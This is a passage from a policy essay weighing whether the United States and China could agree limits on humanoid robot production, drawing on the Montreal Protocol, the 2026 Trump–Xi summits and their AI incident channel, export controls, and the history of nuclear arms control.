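The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better precedent. Its members agreed to cut their own production of CFCs, the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, and later to end it almost entirely. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone produced about a quarter. Nearly every country joined the agreement, which restricted trade with those that stayed out and, from 1990, included a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

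But CFCs had affordable substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell. The substitute for a robot is usually a person, and companies buy robots to replace people. Cheating on the CFC ban also left evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions there fell after a crackdown. A hidden robot factory emits nothing that other countries could measure from a distance.

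### What the governments have agreed so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Days earlier, Trump had said both countries wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

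The incident channel would let either government warn the other about a serious problem with one of its AI models. By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders went slightly further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent described a more specific point, that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), omits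 both the guardrails and the military point, but says Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentions any limit on robots.

Trump also used the trip to warn that AI rules could hamper innovation, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts with Xi's appeal. In a Fox News interview the same day, Trump said that both leaders supported safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). These statements are compatible if Trump wants a few narrow rules and no international regulator, but they don't make clear to other governments which rules would be acceptable.

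The materials and chips that robots need stayed in dispute. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen talks. The talks led to no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

### A channel or a race

Some optimism is reasonable. At the start of 2026, the US and Chinese governments had no agreed way to warn each other about an AI accident, and they now have at least a promise of one. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Xi and Trump also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Trump named super intelligence, the administration's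 term for AI, as an area for more cooperation.

Negotiators often begin with easy subjects. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, argues that early results on farm trade can build trust for harder talks on AI and chips. For robots, the two sides could start by exchanging production figures and agreeing on what counts as a humanoid. This would require little of either side and would reduce the uncertainty that makes joint limits so risky in the restraint game.

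The two governments' actions on robots are evidence against cooperation. China published its new robot export rules eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, and a report of possible American controls on Nvidia's robot computers appeared the same day. Each measure would make it harder for other countries to build good robots without limiting production at home. The American investigation of robot imports and China's funding for robot makers fit the same pattern. Bessent told CNBC that American AI companies need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the American government probably takes a similar view of robots.

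Robot policy today is better described as a race. The AI channel matters mainly as a place for officials to raise the subject if their views change. For China to accept limits, its leaders would have to fear a large robot workforce more than they value leading the industry. They seem worried about losing control of AI but have shown no sign of connecting that worry to the number of robots.

American politics adds another obstacle. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and a looser agreement might not last after the president who made it leaves office. News Made Clear also reports that Trump has said he would accept reasonable safeguards but not measures that destroy trillions of dollars in value. He would probably see a tight cap on robots as one of those measures.

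An accident or attack could change both governments' calculations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's nuclear test, and it wrote its dual-use list after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Its members needed a shock each time, even though they already agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous. If a robot agreement also had to wait for a shock, the robots that caused it would already exist, and their makers would have had time to find other sources of parts.

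Talks can also take a long time to produce limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. If the AI channel led to robot limits at the same pace, the limits would arrive in 2035. If humanoid output doubled every year from IDC's forecast for 2030, factories would be making 24 million a year by then.
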